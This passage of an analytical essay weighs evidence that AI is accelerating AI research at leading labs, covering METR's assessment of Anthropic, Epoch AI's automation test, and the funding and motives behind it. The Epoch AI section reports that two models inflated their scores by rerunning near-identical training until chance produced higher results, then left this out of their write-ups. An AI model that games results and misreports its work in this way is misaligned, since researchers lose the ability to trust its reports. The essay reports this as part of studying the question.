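The tenfold figure, which comes from one of the higher estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would put the core loop above the threshold. The last row reflects that AI helped with the staff's own work, which is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%.

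The fourfold gain is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also refers to Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference refers to Opus 4.8. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey for similar reasons: the sample was small, the questions were imprecise, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent increase. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next few points might help even more. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

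The theory also doesn't explain why a lab would automate a task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost and research that it actually does, but they leave the decision to automate for future work. A lab would have a weaker core loop than its AI made possible if it kept people in charge out of caution, or if it could earn more by selling its computing power to customers than by using it for research.

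### How much research AI already does

Labs publish little about how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that in 2024, experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development, and the final training of its models took 10%. Whitfill and Wu had assumed a ratio of experiments to training of one to three, rather than nine to one. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias their results if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but they had no way to check that it did.

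There is no public figure for how much labs spend on running AI researchers. The best clue is OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different effects on OpenAI's costs. Either way, OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments or customers, so it presumably thought the coding was worth more.

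The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for debugging, running experiments and improving its training systems, and that the amount of text AI produces for each researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that research is progressing faster. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

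*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with researchers from leading labs. By then, it was already common for labs to use their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. One employee had used AI to create about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Labs also know their own models well, which lowers the integration cost that holds back automation elsewhere.

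#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

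The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back.

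METR's observations don't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's resources weren't fixed. Its spending on computing rose more than fourfold in a year. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible for a company whose rivals copy its methods, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

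Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as progress at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. In its amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

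#### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor and told them to invent a better way of training a model. It then compared their results with a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen.

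Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, and only 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time it took. That gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data, but they still couldn't fully match its results.

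This behaviour affects the cost of automation as well as its quality. In the example of the training software, AI saved $200 because planning and checking the job took only $300 of a researcher's time. If they took $600 because the researcher couldn't trust the write-up, the job would cost $800 with AI, which is $100 more than having a person do all of it. As with ordinary work, more reliable models would help more than cheaper computing.

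The test probably understates how useful AI is inside a lab. It covers only one problem and compares AI with a method good enough to publish, while many human projects fail. The AI also works without a researcher to stop it when it goes wrong, whereas METR measured people and AI working together. Both results can be right, because AI can make a lab's researchers much faster before it can replace them.

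### Whether profit is the main constraint

Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money labs spend comes from investors rather than current revenue. They suggest that the economic loops could therefore include the extra money a lab can raise when its models improve.

Suppose a price war halves a lab's gross profit from $10 billion to $5 billion a year, but a breakthrough in automated research persuades investors to provide another $8 billion. The lab then has $13 billion to spend, more than before the price war. If investors instead expect the price war never to end, they might provide nothing, leaving the lab with $5 billion. Outside funding therefore makes a lab's budget depend less on this year's prices and more on what investors expect prices to be in several years.

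In late 2026, the leading labs could still raise very large sums. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's share offering in November came to about $81 billion, more than eight times what the company spent on research and development in the first half of the year. Chip supply and the limits of AI probably restrict how far such labs automate their research more than profit does. A smaller lab that investors expect to fall behind has a much harder time raising money.

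Google and Meta can fund AI research with their advertising income, and may gain from the research even if they sell little access to their models. Google, for example, can use a better model in its search engine. But a rich parent company should still count the cost of computing. When Google uses its chips for its own research, it gives up the rent it could earn by renting them to Anthropic.

A government might also pay for research that no investor would fund, because it wanted a military advantage or didn't want to depend on foreign labs. The research budget would then depend more on politics than on the price of AI. Politics can also hold back even well-funded labs by leaving them nowhere to put their chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

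#### Mission and power

Some people who run labs may care more about what advanced AI does to the world than about profit. They might want to build it first because they think they would be more careful than their rivals, or because they want the power it would bring. Either motive could lead a lab to automate research at a loss.

Labs' public statements about automating AI research fit more than one motive. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and expects it to have "extraordinary potential impacts". Whitfill and Wu quote Amodei's 2025 remark that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That advantage could be commercial, political or military.

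In an essay in September 2026, Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down and wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", Chan and Huamani report. Anthropic's own progress was speeding up at the time, but Amodei might want all the labs to slow down together while believing that Anthropic would only lose its lead if it slowed down alone. Toner and colleagues similarly expect competition to make labs automate as fast as they can, even if their leaders dislike the effects.

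Statements like these can't show how much each motive matters, because talking about its mission may help a lab attract better staff, and talking about automated research may help it attract investors. When AI is cheaper and faster than people, a lab would have reason to use it whether it wants profit, power or to make AI safe.

Decisions in which these motives conflict would be more informative. A lab that cared only about profit wouldn't keep people in charge of research that AI could do well for less money, unless it feared an expensive mistake. Nor would it keep paying for research if it never expected to recover the cost. But to recognise such decisions, outsiders would need detailed figures on a lab's costs and computing. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped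 this part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.
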